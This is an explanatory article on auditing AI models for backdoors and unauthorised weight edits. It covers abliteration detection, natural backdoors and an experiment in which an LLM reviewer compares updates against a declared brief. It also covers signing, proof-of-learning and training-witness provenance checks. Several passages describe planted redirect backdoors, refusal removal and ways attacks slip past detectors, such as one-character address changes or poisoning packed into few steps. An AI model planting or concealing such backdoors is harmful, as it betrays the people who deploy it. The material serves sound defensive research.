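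People also alter models after training by rounding the weights to save memory (quantisation), setting unimportant weights to zero (pruning), or averaging the weights of several models (merging). Hurtado (2026), in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, tested whether some ordinary edits cause false alarms in an audit for *abliteration*, an edit to a model's weights that removes its tendency to refuse harmful requests. The audit combines two signals.

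The first measures how differently the model's activations respond to harmful and harmless requests, along the direction that represents refusal in the base model. Dividing by the base model's own value gives about 1 if refusal is intact and about 0 if it is gone. The second signal resembles one of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' measures, the share of the first singular value, but squares every value:

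$$E_1 = \frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2+\dots},$$

averaged over certain matrices in the middle layers. It is high if one direction dominates the change, as it does when somebody removes a single direction from a matrix.

Hurtado collected 57 public models that no longer refused harmful requests and 37 benign ones, including 26 ordinary fine-tunes and 9 merges:

| Signal | Models without refusals flagged | Benign models flagged |
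|---|---|---|
| Activations (below 0.5) | 63% | 14% |
| Weights (0.5 or above) | 90% | 22% |
| Both combined | 93% | 14% |

The combined score had an AUROC of 0.95. Hurtado chose its threshold using the same models the score was tested on, which gave a false positive rate of 14%. The rate was similar, at 11%, when each model's threshold was chosen without using models from its family. Because there were so few benign models, the true rate behind the 14% could be anywhere from about 5% to 29%.

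Hurtado notes that the five false positives concentrate in merges. Two of the 9 merges and three of the 26 fine-tunes were flagged, which is weak evidence that merges are flagged more often. If the five false positives had been distributed at random among these 35 models, at least two would have been merges 38% of the time.

A more basic problem is that the weight signal responds to any change confined to a few directions, whatever its purpose. An adapter of rank r has r nonzero singular values, and the largest of their squares is at least the average, so its E₁ is always at least 1/r. A legitimate adapter of rank 1 or 2 that changes the measured matrices therefore scores at least 0.5, and this signal flags it. Hurtado demonstrated the problem with a model whose refusals had been removed and then restored by an edit. The restored model refused every harmful test request, but its weight signal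 was 1.0, the highest possible value. The 37 benign models included no safety-hardened model of this kind, so Hurtado regards the measured false positive rate as optimistic.

Other ordinary edits would affect detectors differently. If rounding errors from quantisation behave like independent random noise, a 640 × 640 matrix of them has an E₁ of only about 4/640, or 0.6%, so quantisation should not trigger this signal. The noise could even hide a low-rank edit. Merging a fine-tune in equal parts with its base model halves every entry of the weight difference. This leaves E₁ unchanged because the factor cancels, but it is the kind of change in size that misled Khilar's original detector. These effects are calculated rather than measured. Hurtado's benign models included no quantised or pruned ones, so the audit's false positive rate on them is unknown.

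The analogy with arthritis is therefore loose. Both errors can follow a change made after the system learned what was normal, but the antibodies bind a particular chemical alteration, while no single alteration is common to pruning, quantisation, merging and low-rank edits. An auditor has to test each detector on each kind of edit. Until then, it is sensible to treat a weight anomaly as a reason to look further. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) also found such anomalies after benign adaptation, and does not let them alone trigger its strongest verdict.

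### A false alarm that keeps coming back

Boys with IPEX, a disease caused by mutations in *FOXP3*, lack working regulatory T cells. They often develop diabetes, eczema and severe gut inflammation in their first months, and many die without a transplant of blood-forming cells. Alexander Rudensky's laboratory showed in 2007 that the need for regulatory T cells lasts for life. When the researchers killed these cells in healthy adult mice, the mice developed fatal autoimmune disease within about three weeks. The thymus of these mice had worked normally, so it must have let through many T cells that could attack the body, and the regulatory cells had been restraining them.

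A monitor also needs a way to avoid repeating a false alarm that someone has already explained. Natural backdoors make repetition likely because the same data tend to produce the same weakness. If a supplier retrains a model from scratch on the grocery reviews every month, the monitor may raise the same false alarm each time. If each investigation takes a specialist a day, one harmless shortcut would take up twelve days a year. The specialist may also start to dismiss alarms about that supplier's models without investigating them.

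The resemblance to *FOXP3* deficiency is mostly verbal, though. Regulatory T cells respond to particular antigens and suppress attacks continuously, whereas somebody decides to withdraw an alarm and records the decision. Khilar, Bulut and Hurtado tested collections of separate models, not successive updates from one supplier, so their results don't show how often alarms would recur or how much harm ignoring them would do.

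Many tumours contain large numbers of regulatory T cells, which protect them from immune attack. Exempting a supplier, or every update trained on grocery reviews, would protect a backdoor in the same way. Exempting only the explained finding is safer. If a reviewer has established that the word "tomatoes" misleads a model because of its training data, the monitor can stop reporting that word but still report any other trigger in the same model.

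Treating a flagged model can do more damage than the alarm itself. *LoRA as Oracle* (Arazzi and Nocera, 2026) reports that several methods of removing backdoors greatly reduce a model's ordinary accuracy. The paper's own method fits a small adapter to look for a planted shortcut. It makes larger or smaller repairs depending on how confident the detection is, and can leave the model alone when the detection is uncertain. In the paper's comparison, it was the only method that both erased backdoors and left a benign model intact. In Hurtado's procedure, a flag leads to a manual review, and the reviewer sees both signals. A high weight signal with intact refusals, for example, would suggest a low-rank edit of some other kind.

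### When a false alarm is right about the risk

Flagging a natural backdoor is an error if the flag means that somebody tampered with the model, but it may well be right if the flag means that an attacker could make the model fail with a simple trigger.

Liu and colleagues stress the first meaning. They argue that natural backdoors are inevitable between similar classes and that nobody should blame a model's creators for them. In their view, a user can keep such a model and work around its weaknesses, but should not use a model with a planted backdoor. Tao and colleagues stress the second meaning. They define a backdoor without regard to whether someone planted it, because an attacker can exploit either kind.

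Both positions are reasonable, but mixing them makes false positive rates meaningless. All 56 of Tao and colleagues' clean models had at least one natural backdoor. A scanner that found every one of these backdoors would be correct each time, but as a detector of tampering it would have a false positive rate of 100%. Existing scanners found at most 65 of the 315 natural backdoors, which is a failure under one definition and a partial success under the other. Researchers who report false positives should therefore say whether anyone checked the flagged clean models for working triggers.

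A natural backdoor differs from a planted one in who can exploit it. A planted trigger may be known only to the attacker who planted it, but anyone with the model's weights and a few sample inputs can search for a natural one. Some natural triggers can be found without any computation. Reese and colleagues describe a classifier of satellite images that learns to associate sports fields with schools. An army could then disguise a base as a school by building a football pitch on it.

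Such weaknesses are worth repairing even when nobody has tampered with the model. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) found natural triggers in clean models that recognise digits, traffic signs and faces, with success rates of 81%, 74% and 90%. Repair reduced all three to below 0.3%. Tao and colleagues retrained a classifier against small patches, which reduced the patches' success rate from 95% to 27% and the model's ordinary accuracy from 93% to 91%. Triggers that mixed two pictures still worked every time after the retraining.

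Most of this evidence comes from classifiers. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) extends the search to models that analyse program code. However, Reese and colleagues found very few studies of natural backdoors in large language models, so it is uncertain how many false alarms these backdoors cause there.

The effect of a trigger may be better evidence of its origin in a language model than in a classifier. A natural trigger in a classifier only has to push an input into a class that the model already knows, and many accidental features can do that. Ordinary training data is very unlikely to teach a language model a rule like Bulut's redirect. If an auditor confirms such a rule, a natural backdoor is no longer a plausible explanation, but the owner may still have ordered the change.

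## Checking a change against its declared purpose and origin

Most of the detectors described so far don't check what change the owner ordered or where the update came from. An auditor can check both if the owner states the intended change in a brief and the supplier keeps signed records of the training. The immune system does something roughly like the origin check when natural killer cells attack cells that lack the body's own identity marker, but it has no equivalent of the brief.

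### Missing self

More than fifty years ago, researchers crossed two inbred strains of mice and gave the offspring bone marrow from one of the parent strains. The offspring had the MHC class I proteins of both parents, so nothing in the graft was foreign to them, but they still rejected it.

Klas Kärre explained this in his doctoral thesis in Stockholm in 1981. The graft lacked the other parent's MHC class I proteins, and he proposed that natural killer cells attack cells with few or none of the body's own MHC class I proteins. Immunologists call this the *missing-self* hypothesis. *Fifty Years of Natural Killer Cells* (Lundqvist, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Kärre compared the problem with the Swedish navy's efforts to tell foreign submarines from its own. He made progress when he began asking which cells natural killer cells spare instead of which they kill.

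Malmberg, Sohlberg and colleagues (2017), in *Immune selection during tumor checkpoint inhibition therapy*, review the experiments that followed. Researchers selected mouse tumour cells that had lost their MHC class I proteins. Natural killer cells killed these mutants but not the original tumour cells, and restoring the proteins made the mutants resistant again. Others later found the receptors through which MHC class I inhibits natural killer cells. Blocking these receptors made natural killer cells attack even cells that had the proteins.

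However, a killer cell attacks a target that lacks the mark only if the target also carries molecules that activate the cell, so the attack depends on several signals together.

A virus can also forge the mark. Cytomegalovirus, a common human virus, removes MHC class I from the cells it infects, which helps it escape T cells but should expose it to natural killer cells. The virus also makes a protein called UL18 that resembles MHC class I. According to *Interplay between Human Cytomegalovirus and Intrinsic/Innate Host Responses*, UL18 binds one of the inhibitory receptors 1,000 times as strongly as the real protein.

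A digital signature also marks identity, and it is practically impossible to forge without the signer's secret key. But an animal's immune system has no owner who can declare which changes are wanted, so natural killer cells get no advance signal that a pregnancy is coming or which new proteins will appear.

### Ordering a change in advance

Some regulators already have rules for changes that a manufacturer declares in advance. The FDA (2024), which regulates medical devices in the United States, recommends that manufacturers who want to make later changes to a device's AI software submit a plan that describes the changes and how they will develop, validate and implement them. The EU's AI Act makes an exception for changes foreseen in the conformity assessment, and Recital 128 applies it to systems that keep learning in use.

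Bulut tested whether a language model can use such a statement to judge an update. In the experiment, a company commissions an update to make a small model better at writing code for web requests. The standard brief adds that the update should change nothing else, particularly where requests go. Other briefs permit one specific change, such as sending requests to the same host names under ".invalid" instead of the domain in the task.

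The reviewer has to decide whether the update does anything security-relevant that the brief does not cover. Bulut counts a change as security-relevant if it could affect where the model's code sends requests, what those requests contain, or the code's rules for trusting and checking incoming data. A new style of variable names, for example, does not count.

### Turning a weight difference into a page of text

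A language model can't usefully read 100 million changed numbers, so a script first reduces them to one page with two tables of 40 rows. The script doesn't run any text through either model.

The first table lists tokens that line up with the main directions of the weight difference. The script examines 2,304 directions across all layers. It favours tokens that are rare in clean answers and seldom appear in the same analysis of 30 reference updates.

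The second table concerns the answers to six example tasks, which contain 115 different tokens. For each of these, the script takes the token's representation x and feeds it to one component of the last layer, once with the base model's weights (f₀) and once with the update's (f₁). It then computes

$$s = E\,\big(f_1(x) - f_0(x)\big),$$

where E is the model's table of token representations. The result has one score for every token in the vocabulary, which estimates how much the update raises that token where the model is reading or about to write x. The table shows the five highest scores for each x and compares them with 22 reference updates.

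In one backdoored update, the row for "test" had "invalid" at the top, nine standard deviations above the average score. None of the 22 reference updates had "invalid" among the top five in that row. Every address in the example tasks ends in "test", so a reader can work out that the update replaces that ending with "invalid". Most of the other rows contained punctuation and scraps of code that honest training also changes.

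The page can't show the trigger, because the script looks at single tokens and not at the conditions under which the model writes them.

The reviewer was GPT-6 Astra, a model from OpenAI. It received the brief, the six example tasks and the page, and returned up to three findings and a probability that the update did something security-relevant outside the brief. An update counted as flagged if this probability was above 50%. Bulut fixed the prompt, the threshold and the criteria for success before making the 1,520 test updates, of which 1,424 were full fine-tunes and 96 were LoRA adapters. In 1,462 of the updates, the model learned what it was supposed to, and the results include only these.

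### The same weights under different briefs

These are the main results for full fine-tunes:

| Update | What the brief permitted | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor that redirects requests to ".invalid" | no redirect | 40 of 47 |
| The same backdoor | a redirect to ".invalid" | 1 of 47 |
| The same backdoor | a redirect to some other domain | 42 of 47 |
| Clean | no redirect | 7 of 320 |
| Clean | a redirect | 6 of 320 |
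| Harmless hidden rule | no redirect | 0 of 16 |
| Trained on a partner company's addresses | requests to that partner | 0 of 16 |

The first two rows are the most important. They concern the same 47 files, so by the argument from identical weights, no detector that receives only weights could produce both results. The brief supplied the missing information. In the third row, the reviewer still objected to the wrong domain, so it was not accepting any redirect just because the brief mentioned redirects.

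The reviewer also seems to have relied on the right evidence. In all 40 flagged updates, its first finding correctly described the new address. The reviewer flagged none of the 47 pages when Bulut removed the rows that showed the redirect, but flagged 41 when Bulut removed the same number of other rows.

The result for harmless hidden rules is encouraging but weaker than it looks. Of these 16 updates, 13 renamed a variable when a trigger phrase was present, and three added a harmless header to the request. The reviewer's first finding was about the hidden rule, or something close to it, in only four of the 16 reviews. In those four, it correctly judged the change unimportant, but in the other 12 it may not have noticed the rule. With so few updates, the true rate of false flags could also be as high as 21%.

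The clean updates trained on tasks that openly asked for ".invalid" addresses were meant to test whether the reviewer merely reacts to suspicious words. In some of them, the training answers were identical to those in a backdoored update. The reviewer flagged only 5 of 640.

This is weak evidence about the reviewer's judgement, because hardly any of the pages listed the word "invalid". The base model already wrote such addresses on request in 300 of 300 tests, so it had no new behaviour to learn from the updates. A harder control would need a legitimate skill that puts the same word on the page.

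The correct brief prevents most false alarms about redirects that customers ordered, but not those about other clean updates. Suppose that 10,000 updates include 10 planted redirects and 100 that customers ordered. If the reviewer had only the standard brief, it would flag about 8.5 planted redirects, 85 ordered ones and 218 other clean updates, and under 3% of its flags would be right. With the correct brief for each update, it would flag only about two ordered redirects. But it would still flag the 218 other clean updates, so the share of correct flags would rise only to 3.7%.

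Most of those other false alarms occurred because the reviewer read too much into the page, typically concluding that an update inserted an unrelated word, such as "root" or "list", into an address or path. The reviewer flagged seven clean updates under the standard brief and flagged five of them again when the brief permitted a redirect, so changing the brief does not reliably correct such errors.

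### Backdoors that the page does not show

Bulut designed the page while studying redirects to ".invalid", and it worked less well on other backdoors:

| What the code did when the trigger was present | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Sent the request to an address under ".localhost" | 14 of 16 |
| Sent it to a look-alike address under ".example" | 11 of 16 |
| Sent an extra request to another server | 6 of 15 |
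| Changed one character of the address | 0 of 12 |
| Replaced the check for server errors with one that never fails | 0 of 8 |
| Added a callback address to the request | 2 of 8 |

Another language model, Gemini 4 Argon, proposed the last two backdoors without being told how the review worked. The reviewer caught 2 of the 16 harmful updates with these backdoors. Bulut considers the sample too small for a conclusion, since many of the planned updates never learned their rule, but the result gives no reason to expect success with unfamiliar attacks. The page seems to work when a backdoor replaces a whole token at a position that the script examines. An attacker who registers an address that differs from the real one by a single letter would probably go undetected.

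The method also failed on LoRA adapters. The reviewer flagged none of the 48 poisoned ones, although all had learned the redirect. The second table was empty because these adapters changed only the parts of each layer that gather information from earlier tokens, not the component examined for that table. The first table listed the word "invalid" for only seven of the 48.

The task may not need a language model either. Bulut wrote a simple script that looks for a new word at a position belonging to an address or path. The average of its accuracy on updates that should be flagged and its accuracy on those that should not was 88.8%, compared with 92.8% for the language-model reviewer, and the difference was not statistically significant. At the thresholds fixed in advance, both caught 40 of the 47 backdoors, but the script falsely flagged 26 of the 320 clean updates and the reviewer only seven.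 The reviewer can also read a brief in ordinary English, while the script needs it in a machine-readable form.

Running the models worked better than reading the weights. The base model and the updated model each read the six example tasks with their correct answers, for twelve runs in all. A second script lists the tokens that the update makes at least twice as likely at some point in those answers. Given this list instead of the weight page, the same reviewer flagged 46 of 47 backdoored full fine-tunes and 41 of 48 poisoned adapters. It falsely flagged one of 160 separately trained clean updates and one of 48 clean adapters. Only the improvement on adapters was too large to be explained by chance.

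None of the six tasks contained the trigger phrase, but poisoning had apparently made "invalid" a little more likely at the end of every address, though still too unlikely for the model to write it without the phrase. An attacker might be able to train away this increase. Bulut did not test an attacker who knew about either method, or one who shaped the weights so that the page itself would mislead the reviewer.

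### Signed claims about a model

*Provenance* is the record of where a model came from and how someone actually made it, whereas a brief describes what should have happened. The easiest part of provenance to check is whether the files are the ones the supplier released.

*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenSSF standard under which the recipient recomputes each file's hash and compares it with the signed list. It recommends signing during training and checking the signature whenever somebody uploads the model, puts it into an application or uses it to make another model. The check detects only changes made after signing, so if a supplier signs a model a week after training it, an insider has that week to replace the weights.

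A supplier can sign other statements too. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) describes the general form, in which a named party attests that a model has a certain hash, was made from certain inputs by a certain process, or achieved a certain test score. The recipient has to decide whether to trust that party before relying on the statement. If the statement turns out to be false, the recipient knows whom to trust less in future.

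A valid signature does not show that the claim is true or that the signer's data were clean. A supplier who has unknowingly trained on poisoned data will still produce a valid signature.

A supplier has to commit to the details of training to make a claim about it checkable. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) describes a scheme that uses a *hash tree*. The supplier hashes every item in the record, including the training examples, the order of their use and the settings, then hashes those hashes together in groups until one remains, and signs it. Changing one example afterwards would change the final hash. A verifier who has the data can repeat the training and check whether it produces the same weights.

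### Rerunning a sample of the training

Checking a large training run by repeating it would cost as much as the original run. *Proof-of-learning*, which researchers developed to settle disputes over who owns a model, reduces the cost by repeating only a sample of the run. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) explains that the trainer saves the settings, the sequence of training data and the weights at regular intervals. For each interval sampled, the verifier trains from the saved weights on the recorded data and compares the result with the next saved weights.

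The two will rarely match exactly, because even identical training gives slightly different results on real hardware. Let W₀ and W₁ be the saved weights at the start and end of an interval, and Ŵ₁ the verifier's result. The interval passes if

$$\frac{\lVert \hat W_1 - W_1\rVert}{\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\lVert \hat W_1 - W_0\rVert + \lVert W_1 - W_0\rVert\big)} < \varepsilon.$$

For example, if both runs moved the weights by a distance of 10 and ended 0.2 apart, the error is 2%. The tolerance ε has to be large enough to allow legitimate differences between the runs, so small differences caused by tampering can also fall within it.

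Proof-of-learning only has to defeat forgeries that use less computing power than the real training did. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) sets a stricter goal, *proof-of-training-data*. The trainer must convince a verifier that a particular dataset produced the weights, and any feasible attempt to pass off a different dataset should fail with high probability.

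A trainer can cheat by choosing convenient starting weights. They could even present the finished model as the random starting point and claim that hardly any training was needed. Choi and colleagues prevent this by computing the random seed from a hash of the whole dataset. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the examples, so changing a single bit of the data changes both unpredictably.

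They also found a faster test than retraining. Language models fit text better just after training on it. For a training example d and saved weights W, Choi and colleagues measure this as

$$M(d, W) = \text{average loss on unseen text} - \text{loss on } d.$$

On average, M peaks at the first checkpoint saved after the model trains on d, and then declines. Made-up intermediate checkpoints do not show this pattern. Running these tests on 1% of the data takes about 1.3% as much compute as the original training.

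However, the verifier can't measure M for an example nobody has disclosed. It can detect undisclosed data only if the data move the weights unusually far or if it happens to rerun the interval in which they were used. Choi and colleagues state that their method can't yet detect backdoors, because an attacker can insert one with a small amount of data or a small direct change to the weights.

### Catching undeclared examples

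*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) comes closer to closing this gap. Its software records every training step, not just occasional saved weights. For each step, it stores a hash of the data and a fingerprint of the weights, computed by multiplying each weight matrix by a fixed set of directions. It then replays a random sample of steps to check that training on the declared data produces the next fingerprint. For a model with 2 billion weights, this increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%.

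In their tests, which spread the attacks evenly over training, replaying 1% of the steps detected undeclared data almost every time at the amounts that matter for poisoning. If k steps contain undeclared data and the software replays each step with probability p, it replays at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For p = 1%, this is 92% if each of 250 poisoned documents falls in a different step, but under 10% if the attacker packs them into ten steps. However, Souly and colleagues found that one backdoor needed more poisoned examples when many fell into the same step.

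The guarantee also depends on software that runs on the trainer's own machine. Liu and Sharma obscure its code and assume that the trainer can't imitate, extract or modify it, which is a strong assumption when the trainer controls the computer. A buyer may not need this software for a small fine-tune. Bulut's updates took about a minute and a half each to train and check, so a buyer with the data could repeat the whole training.

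Many suppliers will not hand over their data. A *zero-knowledge proof* would let them prove a statement about the training without revealing the data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit, in which the supplier commits to the dataset and weights, proves that training on that dataset produced those weights, and can later answer an auditor's questions about the hidden data. In principle, an auditor could ask how many training answers contain an unknown web address. But training is much harder to prove than a single answer from a model, because it is long and each step depends on the one before. One system that Liu and Sharma cite takes just under a second per step for a model with only 10 million weights.

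### When the brief is vague

Suppose a company's brief reads "adapt the model to our new servers", and the reviewer finds the update replaces "test" with "invalid". Reading the brief generously would let a planted redirect through, while reading it strictly would flag the change the company wanted. Bulut did not test this case. All the briefs in the experiment were correct and either ruled out redirects or named what was allowed. The prompt also told the reviewer that the destination of a request mattered.

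A change can pass review against a precise brief without doing what the brief asked. The 47 redirects worked only when the trigger phrase was present, but once the brief permitted ".invalid", the reviewer objected to just one of them. If a company had ordered every request moved to the new domain, the review would have passed a model that moved almost none. The reviewer could miss this because the page shows which words changed but not when the model writes them.

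The owner therefore has to check that the update does everything the brief requires and nothing it excludes. Testing a few ordinary requests would expose the missing redirect. It helps to attach such tests to the brief when ordering the update, much as the FDA asks for validation methods along with planned modifications. The brief should also list the exact new addresses. Someone other than the supplier should sign and store it, because an attacker who can edit the brief can authorise the backdoor.

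### A dishonest supplier and an honest one with poisoned data

A dishonest supplier can easily sign a backdoored model. The signature still makes it harder for the supplier to deny responsibility later, which may deter a company with a reputation to lose but does little to deter someone who has just opened an account on a public hub.

If this supplier has to prove what data it trained on, it must either declare the poisoned examples or leave them out. Declaring them exposes them to inspection, and Egler and colleagues' auditing agent did much better with the training data than with the models alone. If the supplier leaves them out, someone who replays the training may discover the omission. The supplier could also train honestly and alter the weights afterwards. Liu and Sharma tried this on a model with 100 million weights, searching for changes that would affect its answers to chosen texts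 but not its fingerprint. The fingerprint check caught every altered model they report.

If the supplier is honest but the data came from a poisoned website, none of these proofs will reveal the poisoning. The supplier declares the dataset truthfully, the replay succeeds and the signature is valid. If someone later identifies the poisoned documents, the owner can still use the training record to look up which models learned from them. Liu and Sharma's system supports this search.

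Before then, only a check of the model or its data can find the backdoor, and comparing the model's changes with the brief is one such check. The comparison works the same way whether the supplier or a stranger planted the redirect, but it becomes less reliable as the share of poisoned training examples falls. Bulut's reviewer caught 15 of 16 backdoors when 22% of the examples were poisoned and 11 of 16 when 4% were. Souly and colleagues planted backdoors with far smaller shares than Bulut tested.

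### Side effects nobody ordered

Every fine-tune has side effects, so a brief that ends "it should change nothing else" can't be taken literally. A model trained on one company's code may start to write shorter comments or lose some of its ability in Finnish. If the reviewer flagged every such effect, almost every honest update would fail. Bulut avoids this by counting only security-relevant changes, so the check needs a definition of harm as well as a declared purpose.

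Any such definition will omit something. Bulut's covers what the model's code sends and trusts, but not the model's refusal of harmful requests, which ordinary fine-tuning can weaken. The weight page probably wouldn't show that loss either, since half of it concerns tokens from six web-request tasks. In all eight updates, the reviewer also missed the planted rule that stopped the model's code from checking for server errors, even though the definition covered it. Honest training on careless examples could teach the same habit.

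When a review finds a change that nobody asked for in the brief, the owner can reject the update on that basis, but needs the training records or an explanation from the supplier to find out whether anyone intended the change. Microsoft points out that harmless failures in building a model can also produce behaviour that looks like a backdoor.
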